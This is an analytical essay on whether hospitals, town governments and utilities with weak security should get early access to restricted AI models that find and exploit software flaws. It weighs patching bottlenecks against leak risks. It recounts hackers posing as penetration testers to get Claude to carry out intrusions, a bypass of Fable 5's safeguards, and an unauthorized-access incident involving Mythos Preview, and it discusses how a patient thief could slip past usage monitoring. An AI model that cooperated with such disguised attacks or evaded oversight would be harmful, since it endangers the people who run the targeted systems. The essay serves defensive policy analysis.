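# Should Weakly Secured Defenders Receive Dual-Use AI Capabilities First?

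## The question and why it arises

Some AI models can find security flaws in software and write code that exploits them. This is a dual-use cyber capability because it helps both attackers and defenders, the people and organizations protecting computer systems they own or have authority to protect. During 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI reserved the least restricted versions of their strongest models for defenders they had vetted, and the US government helped choose them. Large software companies were an easy choice, but it is harder to decide about hospitals, water utilities and town governments, because a successful attack on them does real harm but their own security is often poor.

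Suppose a rural hospital has two IT staff, who look after the patient records, lab computers, phones and help desk. They ask a developer for a restricted model that can find and exploit security flaws, because they want to find the flaws in their own systems before a ransomware gang (criminals who lock an organization's files and demand payment) does.

The argument for saying yes is that the hospital will face attacks that use such models anyway. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. If that forecast is right, refusing the hospital access only leaves its two IT staff unprepared for the new attacks. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis of the early access programs, listed schools, hospitals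 and utilities among the organizations left out, unable to afford the best defenses or to replace systems too old to receive fixes. If developers serve the best-secured organizations first, the extra time goes to organizations that already have security teams, and attackers can turn to the rest.

The argument for saying no is that the hospital may not be able to keep the model to itself. Two overstretched people may share a password, forget to close a former contractor's account, or leave the model's findings in an ordinary mailbox. An intruder could then use the model or read the list of security flaws. Either would be a leak, which here means any route by which a model, access to it, or its sensitive output reaches someone not meant to have it. The damage would extend to everyone else who runs the same software, none of whom agreed to the risk. The hospital might also gain little, since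 it did not write most of its software and has to wait for the makers to fix it. Just Security reports an actual leak, in which at least one group got into Anthropic's restricted model through one of the company's vendors.

Both arguments start from the fact that the hospital is badly defended. People disagree mostly about how much the hospital could do with what the model finds, how likely a leak is, and how much a leak would add to what attackers already have.

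### How a flaw becomes an exploit and then a patch

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its makers never intended. Suppose a program sets aside memory for a 20-character name but never checks the length. A longer name spills into the neighboring memory, and a carefully built one can change what the program does next. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of the flaw, in this case an overlong name that crashes the machine or gives an attacker control of it. A patch is the maker's correction, perhaps one line that checks the length, sent to customers as an update. A zero-day is a flaw that has no patch because the maker does not yet know about it.

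Such mistakes can remain in programs for decades. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described three examples that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. The maintainers have patched all of them.

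A patch protects a machine only once someone installs it, which usually takes weeks to months, according to Just Security. The patch also reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare the old code with the new. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a Windows kernel flaw that was already public. So when a big software maker releases a fix, attackers tend to have a working exploit before a hospital with two IT staff has installed it.

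Attackers and defenders do nearly the same work. Both read code, look for an input the programmer didn't expect, and test it. Defenders often want a working exploit too, because it proves that a reported flaw is real and shows how urgently it needs fixing. Their work differs after that, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker breaks in. Someone who asks a model to check code for flaws could be an attacker or a defender, and the request may read the same in both cases.

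Developers try to separate the two with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block risky requests. These also block a good deal of honest work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledged that the safeguards on its generally available models stop most cyber work. The hospital's staff can still use those models to review code, patch known problems and sort through security alerts, but they will probably need special permission to use them for testing whether an intruder could actually get in.

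### Maturity, criticality and the head start

The hospital is a worrying recipient because its operational security is weak. Operational security means the everyday practices that keep an organization's accounts, tools and secrets out of others' hands, such as closing a departing employee's account the same day. Maturity is broader and covers both how secure an organization is and how able it is to adopt AI tools. Criticality is how much harm would follow if somebody disrupted or compromised the organization.

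A major operating system maker is high in both maturity and criticality, which makes it a keystone defender. The hospital, like many utilities, is a low-maturity critical actor, though its criticality depends on the scale one uses. If the only emergency room for an hour's drive shuts down, people nearby may die. But Anthropic estimated that for most of the organizations it admitted in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on any rural hospital could.

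A developer can give chosen defenders a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Differential access is the general strategy of shaping who can use AI cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. It has three approaches, which grow stricter as the capability grows more dangerous. Under Promote Access, meant for lower-risk capabilities, a developer opens a model widely and encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with subsidies or early access. Under Manage Access, the developer checks who its users are, controls what each of them can do, and may favor those whose work protects others, such as software suppliers. Deny by Default is for the most dangerous capabilities, which would give a user something like the hacking power of a state, and it admits only a few defenders, after rigorous vetting and under constant monitoring.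 Developers can mix the approaches, and even the strictest leaves some defenders with access, because attackers may steal a strong model, build their own, or use a freely downloadable one that is only slightly weaker. As a rule, the more capable the model, the more mature a defender must be to receive it. If the developer applies that rule mechanically, the hospital will be among the last to receive the strongest tools, unless the developer finds another way to make up for its weak security.

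### How the question became practical in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Instead, it gave about 50 organizations access through Project Glasswing. The company named 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and added more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Most were keystone defenders or close to it.

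OpenAI was less restrictive. According to *Mythos Fallout, U.S. Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026), it released GPT-5.5 to all its customers, relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests, and loosened them for security workers who proved who they were. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 might be better than Mythos at cybersecurity tasks. Yet the White House reportedly opposed a plan by Anthropic, the more cautious company, to give another 70 companies access to Mythos.

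Uren doubted that staggered access achieves much. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, had used older models, some freely downloadable, to rediscover bugs that Mythos had found. If a skilled person can do that, a head start helps less than it seems to, and a leak does less harm. But Provos is an expert who built special software to steer the models. The two people at the hospital lack that expertise, as do many criminals. A stronger model would give both groups some of it, so the objection is much weaker in this case.

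Quartz (2026) reported in May that members of Congress and others had objected to Anthropic's limits on sharing Mythos's findings, arguing that the limits could disadvantage smaller organizations. Anthropic loosened its rules so that partners could pass key information to outsiders.

On June 2 Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Power, water and healthcare were now better represented, though each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. A week later Anthropic launched two new models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, and Anthropic explained that Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas. The same day, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*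 (2026) observed that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced cyber capabilities.

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government issued a directive that used export controls to bar foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included the company's own foreign employees. The directive did not order a shutdown for everyone, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers and left its other models running.

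The cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same, and that the technique essentially amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic had an interest in minimizing the problem, but if its description is right, the government treated a kind of request that defenders make every working day as a security breach. That shows how hard it is to separate acceptable requests from dangerous ones in this kind of work.

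The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that the administration lifted the controls on the public model, Fable 5, on June 30, 18 days after it had gone offline. Access returned on July 1. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The company was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad. At the administration's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government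 had approved. Any defender that builds its security around a restricted model now has to plan for the possibility of suddenly losing access through no fault of its own.

Access widened in August, when Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that the company's code-scanning product now ran on Mythos 5. Security firms were also starting to build the model into tools that hospitals and utilities already use, so that customers would receive a patch or an alert but could not instruct the model themselves.

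In October Anthropic changed its admissions to tiered access, which gives groups of users different levels of capability according to set criteria. The lowest of the three levels, in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, is open to operators of critical infrastructure that can attest to having certain login controls, and the company aims to decide on applications within two days. That month Anthropic (2026) also launched a program that provides models, engineers and threat research to those who protect the control systems of power grids, water systems and transportation networks.

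Anthropic released the newest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, keeping the division between a safeguarded public model and one that organizations must apply to use (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On November 30 it opened Mythos 5.2 to verified government security teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for US government work (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026). A hospital that had no realistic chance of access in April can now at least apply.

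### What "first" can mean

Anyone who says the hospital should get the capability first is answering three questions: whether the hospital should get it at all, in what form, and before whom.

Whether the hospital should get the capability depends on whether the good it could do outweighs the harm a leak could cause, and that balance depends heavily on the form of access. With direct access, the hospital's staff can give the model instructions, and so can anyone who steals their login. With output-only access, staff receive only a predetermined product of the model, such as a patch. Anthropic argued in August that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access, and that the risk is much lower when users can receive only specific outputs. The company sells both kinds of access, but its reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a thief cannot request an exploit without a way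 to instruct the model. A hospital that cannot be trusted with direct access may therefore still be a good recipient of patches, which makes the dilemma less sharp than it would be if direct access were the only option.

"First" can mean before attackers or before other defenders, and the two are easy to confuse. Thousands of defenders can share a head start over attackers. Priority over other defenders matters when something is scarce, such as the developer's time to vet applicants or software makers' time to fix the flaws the models find. Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Where that is so, the hospital may do better if the maker of its software gets the capability first and sends it the fixes, provided somebody at the hospital has time to install them.

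Waiting also has risks. On June 2, Anthropic forecast that other companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months, and six months had passed by early December. A hospital that gets access now could be ahead of most other hospitals but only barely ahead of the attackers.

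## What weakly secured defenders gain from early access

What a hospital, town or utility gains from early access depends on how much harm it can expect from attacks, and on what share of that harm the capability would prevent that tools anyone can buy would not. An organization can be badly exposed and still gain little if it can't act on what the model finds.

### Why neglected targets become worth attacking

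*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that AI will sharply raise the exposure of "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, understaff their security and install patches late. Such organizations are common. A UK government survey cited in the paper found that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

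Most weakly secured defenders have escaped serious attack so far. Murphy and Stone attribute this to a shortage of skilled attackers, who have limited time and so choose the most profitable targets. Suppose a gang thinks it has a one in ten chance of getting $50,000 out of a small town, which makes an attempt worth $5,000 on average. If the attempt takes $8,000 worth of skilled labor, the gang leaves the town alone. If an AI system can do most of the work for $1,000, the town becomes a target even though nothing about it has changed.

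AI also increases the number of attackers, because people who lack the skill can get help from a model. And it may hide the habits investigators use to identify culprits, such as reused code or regular working hours, so that fewer attackers fear arrest. Attackers may also have spared small targets to avoid provoking governments, but Murphy and Stone argue that such restraint is hard to keep up among many attackers, who can't predict how much damage they will do.

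The second half of the argument is that AI speeds up attacks. It shortens the time from a published patch to a working exploit, and it helps attackers look for similar flaws in nearby code and search the internet for unpatched machines. An organization that takes two months to patch would therefore have to become faster than today's best defenders, which would be hard when it has never kept up with average ones.

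The paper's main example is Equifax, the American credit bureau. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications, announced a critical flaw. Equifax circulated the warning and patched its systems within days, except for one old application that nobody remembered. Attackers got in through it on May 13 and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax did not notice until July 30. An internal audit years earlier had recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of its systems, and Equifax had done neither in time. Equifax lost track of a server despite having a security chief and an IT department, so a town clerk's office can too.

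Murphy and Stone concede that one case does not prove a trend, and in August 2025 they were mostly forecasting. Later data fit their forecast that attacks would become easier fairly well. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches up to November 2025, found attackers using AI to choose targets, break in and write malicious software. They mostly used it for well-known techniques, and fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations involved unusual ones. Making well-known techniques easier to use is a serious problem for organizations that don't already stop them.

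The evidence on speed is more mixed. The security chief of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that supports many local governments, cites a Google estimate that attackers now begin exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before a patch is available. But Atkinson's *Security Stagflation* also reports an objection from FIRST, an association of security response teams. FIRST filtered the flaws published in 2026 by whether attackers were exploiting them or seemed likely to. Only about 7% met either test, and the amount of urgent patching had stayed nearly flat. So the danger is smaller than the number of newly found flaws suggests, at least for a team that can tell which 7% matter, a skill Atkinson thinks is in short supply.

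### Exposure by sector

**State and local government.** Some rural towns and school districts have no security staff. Axios' *AI hacking era could hit hardest at state and local level*, published in May 2026, quotes an official at the Center for Internet Security who has seen the school nurse or the town clerk's grandson running IT. Many local bodies still lack a list of their own machines or a second login step. In a survey released in April by the state IT chiefs' association and Deloitte, 63% of state security chiefs were not confident that their state could protect the data of its agencies and public universities, and 47% lacked confidence in their defenses against AI-enabled attacks. Towns are presumably worse off than the states.

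Verizon counted 2,410 breaches in public administration, a category that includes national agencies. Attackers got in by exploiting software flaws in 40% of them, compared with 31% across all sectors. But insiders caused 44% of the sector's breaches, often by sending a letter or email to the wrong person, and a model that finds software flaws does not prevent those breaches.

Ruger and Barbeschi, in *Target-rich, cyber-poor*, cite a survey in which 92% of healthcare organizations suffered at least one cyberattack in 2025, though the figure doesn't show how many of those attacks did serious harm. A separate industry analysis of 2.25 million connected medical devices found that 96% of the organizations it covered had devices with flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Worldwide, the average healthcare breach cost $7.42 million. After attacks on two hospitals in Delhi in June 2025, staff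 had to use manual systems to keep treating patients.

Becker's Hospital Review noted that healthcare had 1,438 breaches in Verizon's data, the fourth-most of any sector. Only about 20% of them began with an exploited flaw, and staff mistakes are a persistent cause. Money was a motive in 99%, so the calculation about the gang and the small town applies to hospitals with almost no change.

**Water and power utilities.** Espionage was a motive in 71% of the 597 utility breaches Verizon analyzed, and money in 36%. A foreign intelligence service does not need a water company to be able to pay a ransom, so low profits for attackers never protected utilities as well as they protected other small organizations. Cheaper attacks may still matter, since they make smaller utilities worth a spy agency's effort.

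Utilities are especially weak in operational technology, the computers that control pumps, valves and switches. Manufacturers designed many of these systems decades ago without modern login checks, and a utility can't casually restart a machine that is treating drinking water. In *The 2026 Aspen Cyber Summit at Plaintext Speed*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) wrote that speakers at a November conference put patch rates for this equipment at 10 to 20 percent in some environments, with some devices connected directly to the internet. Another panel described rural areas where security is a part-time job. Operators of the main US power grid must also meet security standards whose paperwork can slow them in adopting any new tool. In *US cyber resilience, oversight tested in series of attacks*, Jones (2026) reported in October that attacks on key industrial sites were raising alarm.

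The breach counts show that all three sectors are exposed, for somewhat different reasons. Verizon warns that reporting rules differ between industries, so the counts can't be used to rank the sectors by danger.

### One finding, from discovery to fix

Suppose the rural hospital gets the restricted model and, within an hour, uses it to find that an outsider can get into the appointment server without a password. Several people then have to work on responding to that finding.

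Somebody must first check whether the flaw is real and serious, a step known as triage. Anthropic's own scan of open-source software (code that anyone can read and use, often maintained by volunteers) gives an idea of the effort. By May, six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic staff, had assessed 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. That is a good record for a machine, but more than a third of the reports were still false or exaggerated, and the hospital has no outside firms to sort them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes a much worse result: the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. Unlike those maintainers, who know their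 code well, the hospital's two staff have never seen the code of their appointment software.

If the flaw is real, the hospital has to report it to the software's maker and wait for a patch. In Anthropic's project, serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some open-source maintainers asked the company to slow its reports because they could not keep up.

Then the patch arrives, and the hospital has to test it. The appointment server exchanges data with the lab and billing systems, and an update could break either connection. The staff need a copy of the system to test on, a quiet night to install the update, and a way to undo it if it fails. Afterwards they must check that no forgotten server still runs the old version, as one did at Equifax. Even larger organizations are slow to patch. In Verizon's data, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws that attackers were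 known to be exploiting, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days.

Writing the patch for a serious finding takes two weeks and installing it takes 43 days, so each finding takes about eight weeks, not counting triage. A six-month head start is enough time for about three such rounds, one after the other. Two people who also run the phones can't work on hundreds of findings at once, as a well-staffed company can.

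Anthropic calls verifying and patching the new bottleneck. In May, it said that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to open-source projects. It said the count was low because most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get, some patches go out without public notice, and the people who fix software were already overloaded.

Later counts suggest that the overload is a large part of it. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the company's totals for flaws of every severity on May 22, when it had disclosed 1,596 and knew of 97 patches. By November 2, it had disclosed 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of flaws without a known patch tripled to about 4,460. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws disclosed by May 22, they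 would cover less than 40% of those flaws, for which the 90 days had long since run out.

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, reports a lower fix rate, with maintainers having fixed 217 of 37,966 findings. Its total includes tens of thousands of findings that are not yet public, so it is a weaker measure of how maintainers treat the reports they receive. Outsiders cannot fully settle the matter. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier found something odd in the May data and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Still, nobody in this dispute thinks maintainers have fixed flaws as fast as they are found.

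Axios reached a similar conclusion about local government in May. Even with tools like Mythos, state and local bodies probably won't have the people or money to fix everything the tools uncover. Chris Grove of the security firm Nozomi Networks said that adding AI to bad security would leave an organization with "a whole lot of crappy cybersecurity problems to solve". For that reason, some local bodies were not seeking access.

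### Writing software and running it

An organization that writes its own code can change it the same afternoon, without waiting for a software maker. Anthropic reported that customers using its code-scanning product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with an ordinary public model, far more than the open-source maintainers had patched. It attributed the difference to these customers mostly fixing their own code.

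A state agency that maintains its own benefits system could gain in the same way, and so could a large hospital group with its own programmers. Rural hospitals and small water companies mostly run products made by others, whose code they cannot correct. If they find a flaw, they can report it, and they may also be able to switch off the faulty feature or disconnect the machine from the internet, which is valuable and sometimes urgent.

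They also depend on manufacturers for fixes. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in software that encrypts internet traffic. Web companies upgraded quickly, but customers who had bought industrial controllers or firewalls containing the same software had to wait for each manufacturer to rebuild and test its product. Murphy and Stone write that this took weeks, and that some fixes never came because the manufacturer had gone out of business.

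Organizations like these already have more patches than they can install. One November roundup of updates, CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, listed 318 fixes from the business software company Atlassian and 204 for Google's Chrome browser. Chrome can usually update itself, but updating a hospital's imaging system may require a visit from the manufacturer's technician.

### How attackers got into infrastructure

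Attackers exploit misconfigurations as well as software flaws. Misconfigurations are weaknesses in how someone set up a product, and they would exist even if its code were perfect. Five well-known attacks on infrastructure show how much misconfigurations can matter.

| Attack | Flaws in software | Misconfiguration | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power grid, 2015 and 2016 | Windows flaws | Weak separation between networks; poorly protected remote access | Both, mostly misconfiguration |
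| Dragonfly 2.0, against energy companies, 2015–2018 | Flaws at less secure suppliers | No second login step on some systems | Both, mostly misconfiguration |
| Triton, against an industrial plant's safety system, 2017 | None of importance | Safety system reachable from the office network; weak workstation security | Misconfiguration |
| Israeli water systems, 2020 | None of importance | Remote controls exposed, with weak logins | Misconfiguration |
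| Colonial Pipeline, US, 2021 | None of importance | No second login step for remote access | Misconfiguration |

A model that finds unknown flaws in code would not have helped with the main weakness in any of these cases. Someone with a list of the connected machines and a short checklist could have found most of those weaknesses.

Five cases are not many, though, and all date from 2021 or earlier. In Verizon's data, exploiting software flaws has since become the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31% of breaches, while the use of stolen or guessed logins has fallen to 13%. Software flaws therefore matter to utilities today.

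But the remedy for a small organization changes less than one might expect. When a patch exists but nobody has installed it, an inventory shows which machines need it. When there is no patch yet, the organization can keep the vulnerable machine off the internet and watch for signs of intrusion. For each new warning, Atkinson suggests asking whether the organization has the affected product, whether an attacker could reach it, and whether another control already blocks the attack. A model with a good inventory could answer these questions for every alert in the hospital's queue, which would save the two staff more time than another list of flaws would.

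In May, Anthropic advised network operators to harden default settings, require a second login step and keep full logs. The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* also concludes that basic practices remain the most effective defense.

Offensive ability could help even here. In a penetration test, the model would try to break into the hospital's systems, exploiting a careless setting as readily as a flaw in the code. It might also show that three minor weaknesses together lead to the patient records, which no checklist would reveal. The test is most useful to an organization that has already done the checklist, because otherwise it may only find problems the hospital could have found for free, such as a remote login with no second step.

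Networks vary more from company to company than code does, because most programmers use a few common languages. Murphy and Stone therefore expect companies to struggle to fit AI monitoring into their own systems and to pay for running it continuously. Inventory and monitoring tools, which would help the hospital most, may be the hardest for it to set up, which is one reason to deliver them through a supplier that already manages its systems.

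### When the model also writes the patch

Supporters of early access can reply that all this describes a model that only finds problems, whereas newer models also fix them. In June Anthropic said that many of its partners were using Mythos Preview to write patches and check software before release, and that such models could also automatically detect and respond to attacks. Jason Kwon of OpenAI told the November conference about models that can find a bug and draft a patch in 18 minutes.

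This helps software makers a good deal and their customers later, but it helps the rural hospital less directly. A drafted patch may not work. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 US government competition for automated systems, the entrants found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. Even with a perfect patch, the hospital still has to test it, wait for a quiet night to install it and search for forgotten servers that need it. hrbrmstr said that a patch written in minutes does nothing for a water utility with one part-time IT person and no time set aside for updates. The hospital also could not legally or practically rewrite its vendor's medical software.

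Automated detection and response is a stronger reply, because it does work the hospital isn't doing at all. Two people cannot watch a network around the clock. At the same conference, a security executive said that in the fastest case his company saw last year, an intruder began spreading from the first machine to others within 27 seconds. hrbrmstr called the number cherry-picked, but even an intruder who takes an hour will usually spread before anyone responds if the hospital's IT staff are asleep. Software that notices the intrusion and cuts off the infected machine could protect the others.

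Some evidence suggests that advanced models can do this kind of work. Anthropic, which sells Mythos Preview, reported one case in which the model helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after an attacker had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. That bank, however, had its own security staff. In a hospital, somebody also needs to work out limits on the response beforehand, because disconnecting the wrong machine could interrupt care.

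### A rough estimate for the hospital

Suppose the hospital has a 20% chance of a serious breach in the coming year, and a breach would do $5 million of damage to the hospital and its patients. The expected harm is then $1 million. A public agency should count the patients' share in full, even though the hospital's own budget may not reflect it.

If exploited flaws cause a fifth of that $1 million in harm, in line with their share of healthcare breaches, they cost $200,000. If the restricted model lets the two staff find and fix one in ten of those flaws before an attacker exploits them, it saves $20,000. A monitoring tool that prevented 30% of the total harm would save $300,000. All of these numbers except the fifth are invented, but the savings from finding flaws stay small unless the staff can fix far more of what the model finds.

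The larger figure supports early access only if monitoring requires the restricted model. Public models can already sort alerts, review settings and find many flaws. If a public model could provide $250,000 of the $300,000, early access would be worth the remaining $50,000, and only until similar models became available to everyone.

Monitoring remains the better use of the hospital's time even as exposure rises. If cheaper attacks double its risk, both gains double, so their ranking stays the same. Murphy and Stone's argument is therefore a strong reason to help weakly secured defenders soon, but a much weaker reason for giving them a tool that finds exploits.

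An organization with programmers and its own code gains more from early access because it can fix most of the vulnerabilities it finds. Demand seems to partly reflect this difference. In May, while some local bodies held back, security officials from more than a dozen states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google asking to join projects that test new models' cyber capabilities.

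## How an AI capability can leak through a recipient

A developer has to weigh what the rural hospital gains against the risk of a leak. The developer can cancel a stolen login, but a stolen exploit works on every machine that still lacks the patch. The table sorts the possible leaks for a hosted model, the usual arrangement, in which the model runs on computers the developer controls and customers send it requests over the internet.

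| What leaks | Does the hospital hold it? | How might somebody notice? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No | Unusually large transfers out of the developer's systems | No |
| Account or access key | Yes, if it has direct access | Odd hours, volumes or targets in the usage logs | The developer can cancel it, but the thief keeps anything already made with it |
| Exploits and lists of unfixed flaws | Yes, if the model reports its findings | Often only when an attack begins | No, though patches gradually make them useless |
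| Supporting software | Rarely | Copies appear online | No |
| Misuse by an insider | Its staff have the opportunity | Requests that don't match the hospital's own systems | The hospital can close the account, but the insider may keep copies |

### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Someone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model unmonitored and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot switch that copy off.

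A hospital that uses a hosted model never receives the weights, so poor password security there can't leak them. An intruder in its network gains only the hospital's ability to query the model. The government hacking tools that leaked in the past were very different, because they were files that anyone could copy in full.

A thief could still use an account to collect many thousands of the model's answers and train another model on them. This would copy part of the ability without access to the weights, but the developer might notice the heavy traffic it requires.

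### Accounts and access keys

With direct access, the hospital would hold a login or an API key, a long string of characters that a program sends with each request to identify the customer. The developer's computers treat anyone who sends that string as the hospital. Keys are easy to lose track of because staff paste them into scripts, setup files and emails. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), from California's state cybersecurity center (CAL-CSIC), relays a warning from the security firm Mandiant that models this capable put exposed keys at risk.

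A thief can use a stolen key or sell its use to others. A key to a restricted model should be worth more than an ordinary one because it comes with fewer safeguards, but ordinary models already help attackers a good deal. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos. The report argues that AI's help in writing exploits is a smaller danger than the speed and reach it gives attackers at every stage of an attack. If so, a thief who steals the hospital's key gains less than one might expect from access to a restricted model, at least for routine break-ins.

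The developer of a hosted model can see how customers use it, and this visibility has exposed attackers before. In 2025 Chinese hackers used Claude against roughly 30 companies and government agencies, and CBS News reported that a small number of the attacks succeeded. The hackers got the model to cooperate by presenting the attacks as a legitimate penetration test, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Attack Reveals New Risks for Industries and Regulators*, and it did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Requests arrived faster than any human team could have sent them, and Anthropic reportedly discovered the campaign during routine monitoring.

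Hackers with the hospital's key could more easily pass off their attacks as legitimate, because the hospital has the account to run penetration tests. To catch them, the developer would have to notice that the systems being tested belonged to someone else.

Monitoring can also conflict with privacy. The hospital may not want the developer to store its requests, because they may contain patient data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. That makes it easier for a hospital to accept monitoring. But if nobody keeps the conversations, investigators may struggle to work out which exploits a thief obtained.

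Cancelling access is the easy part. Anthropic cut off every customer of two models in June, so it can presumably cut off one hospital.

### The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

The best-documented leak of a restricted cyber model began on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, when a handful of people started using Mythos Preview without permission. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members gather information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported the leak two weeks later, based on documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

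One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group used this person's credentials. It guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses, helped by details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup. If this account is right, the model was protected partly by outsiders not knowing its web address.

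The group had access for at least two weeks and was still using the model when Bloomberg published its story on April 21. By April 28, CAL-CSIC had told California's public agencies in a bulletin that Anthropic had revoked the access and that three people were involved. The access therefore lasted about three weeks at most. The bulletin dates the model's release to April 14, a week later than the other accounts do.

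The group used Mythos regularly during that time, though not for cybersecurity, according to the Reuters summary in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Its members described themselves as curious, and they reportedly avoided offensive tasks to escape detection by Anthropic. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models.

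Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through the environment of one of its vendors. It said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity extended beyond that vendor, and it later said it had ended the access. The claims that the access began on launch day, that the address was guessed, that a contractor played a role and that the use was harmless come from Bloomberg's reporting, not from Anthropic. The claim of harmless use rests largely on the word of people who had reason to play the incident down.

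Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests, but doesn't prove, that it learned of the group from journalists. If so, its monitoring missed people who asked for nothing alarming. The hackers of 2025 were exposed by the speed and volume of their requests, but a patient thief could behave like the Discord group for two weeks and then ask for one exploit, which would take a single night. The Next Web recounts how Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos before going to bed to find ways of taking over a computer remotely, and had complete, working exploits by morning. A thief would still have the exploit even if Anthropic revoked their access the next day.

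The contractor in this case worked for Anthropic, and none of the accounts traces the access to any of the roughly 50 organizations in Glasswing. The group would have got in even if all of those organizations had had very strong security, so the case is not a good reason to keep the hospital out, though people may cite it as one. The case also doesn't show that recipients are safe. Most of the first recipients had strong security teams, so their record is weak evidence about a hospital with two IT staff, and a leak as quiet as this one could have gone unnoticed.

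The case does show that a leak needs no skilled attack when someone with a valid login is willing to share it. Hospitals have contractors too, such as the firm that services the scanners and the consultant who set up the billing system. A developer that gives a hospital access should expect that some of them could get hold of the login. We can't tell how often they would misuse it from a single case at a different kind of organization.

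### Exploits and lists of unfixed flaws

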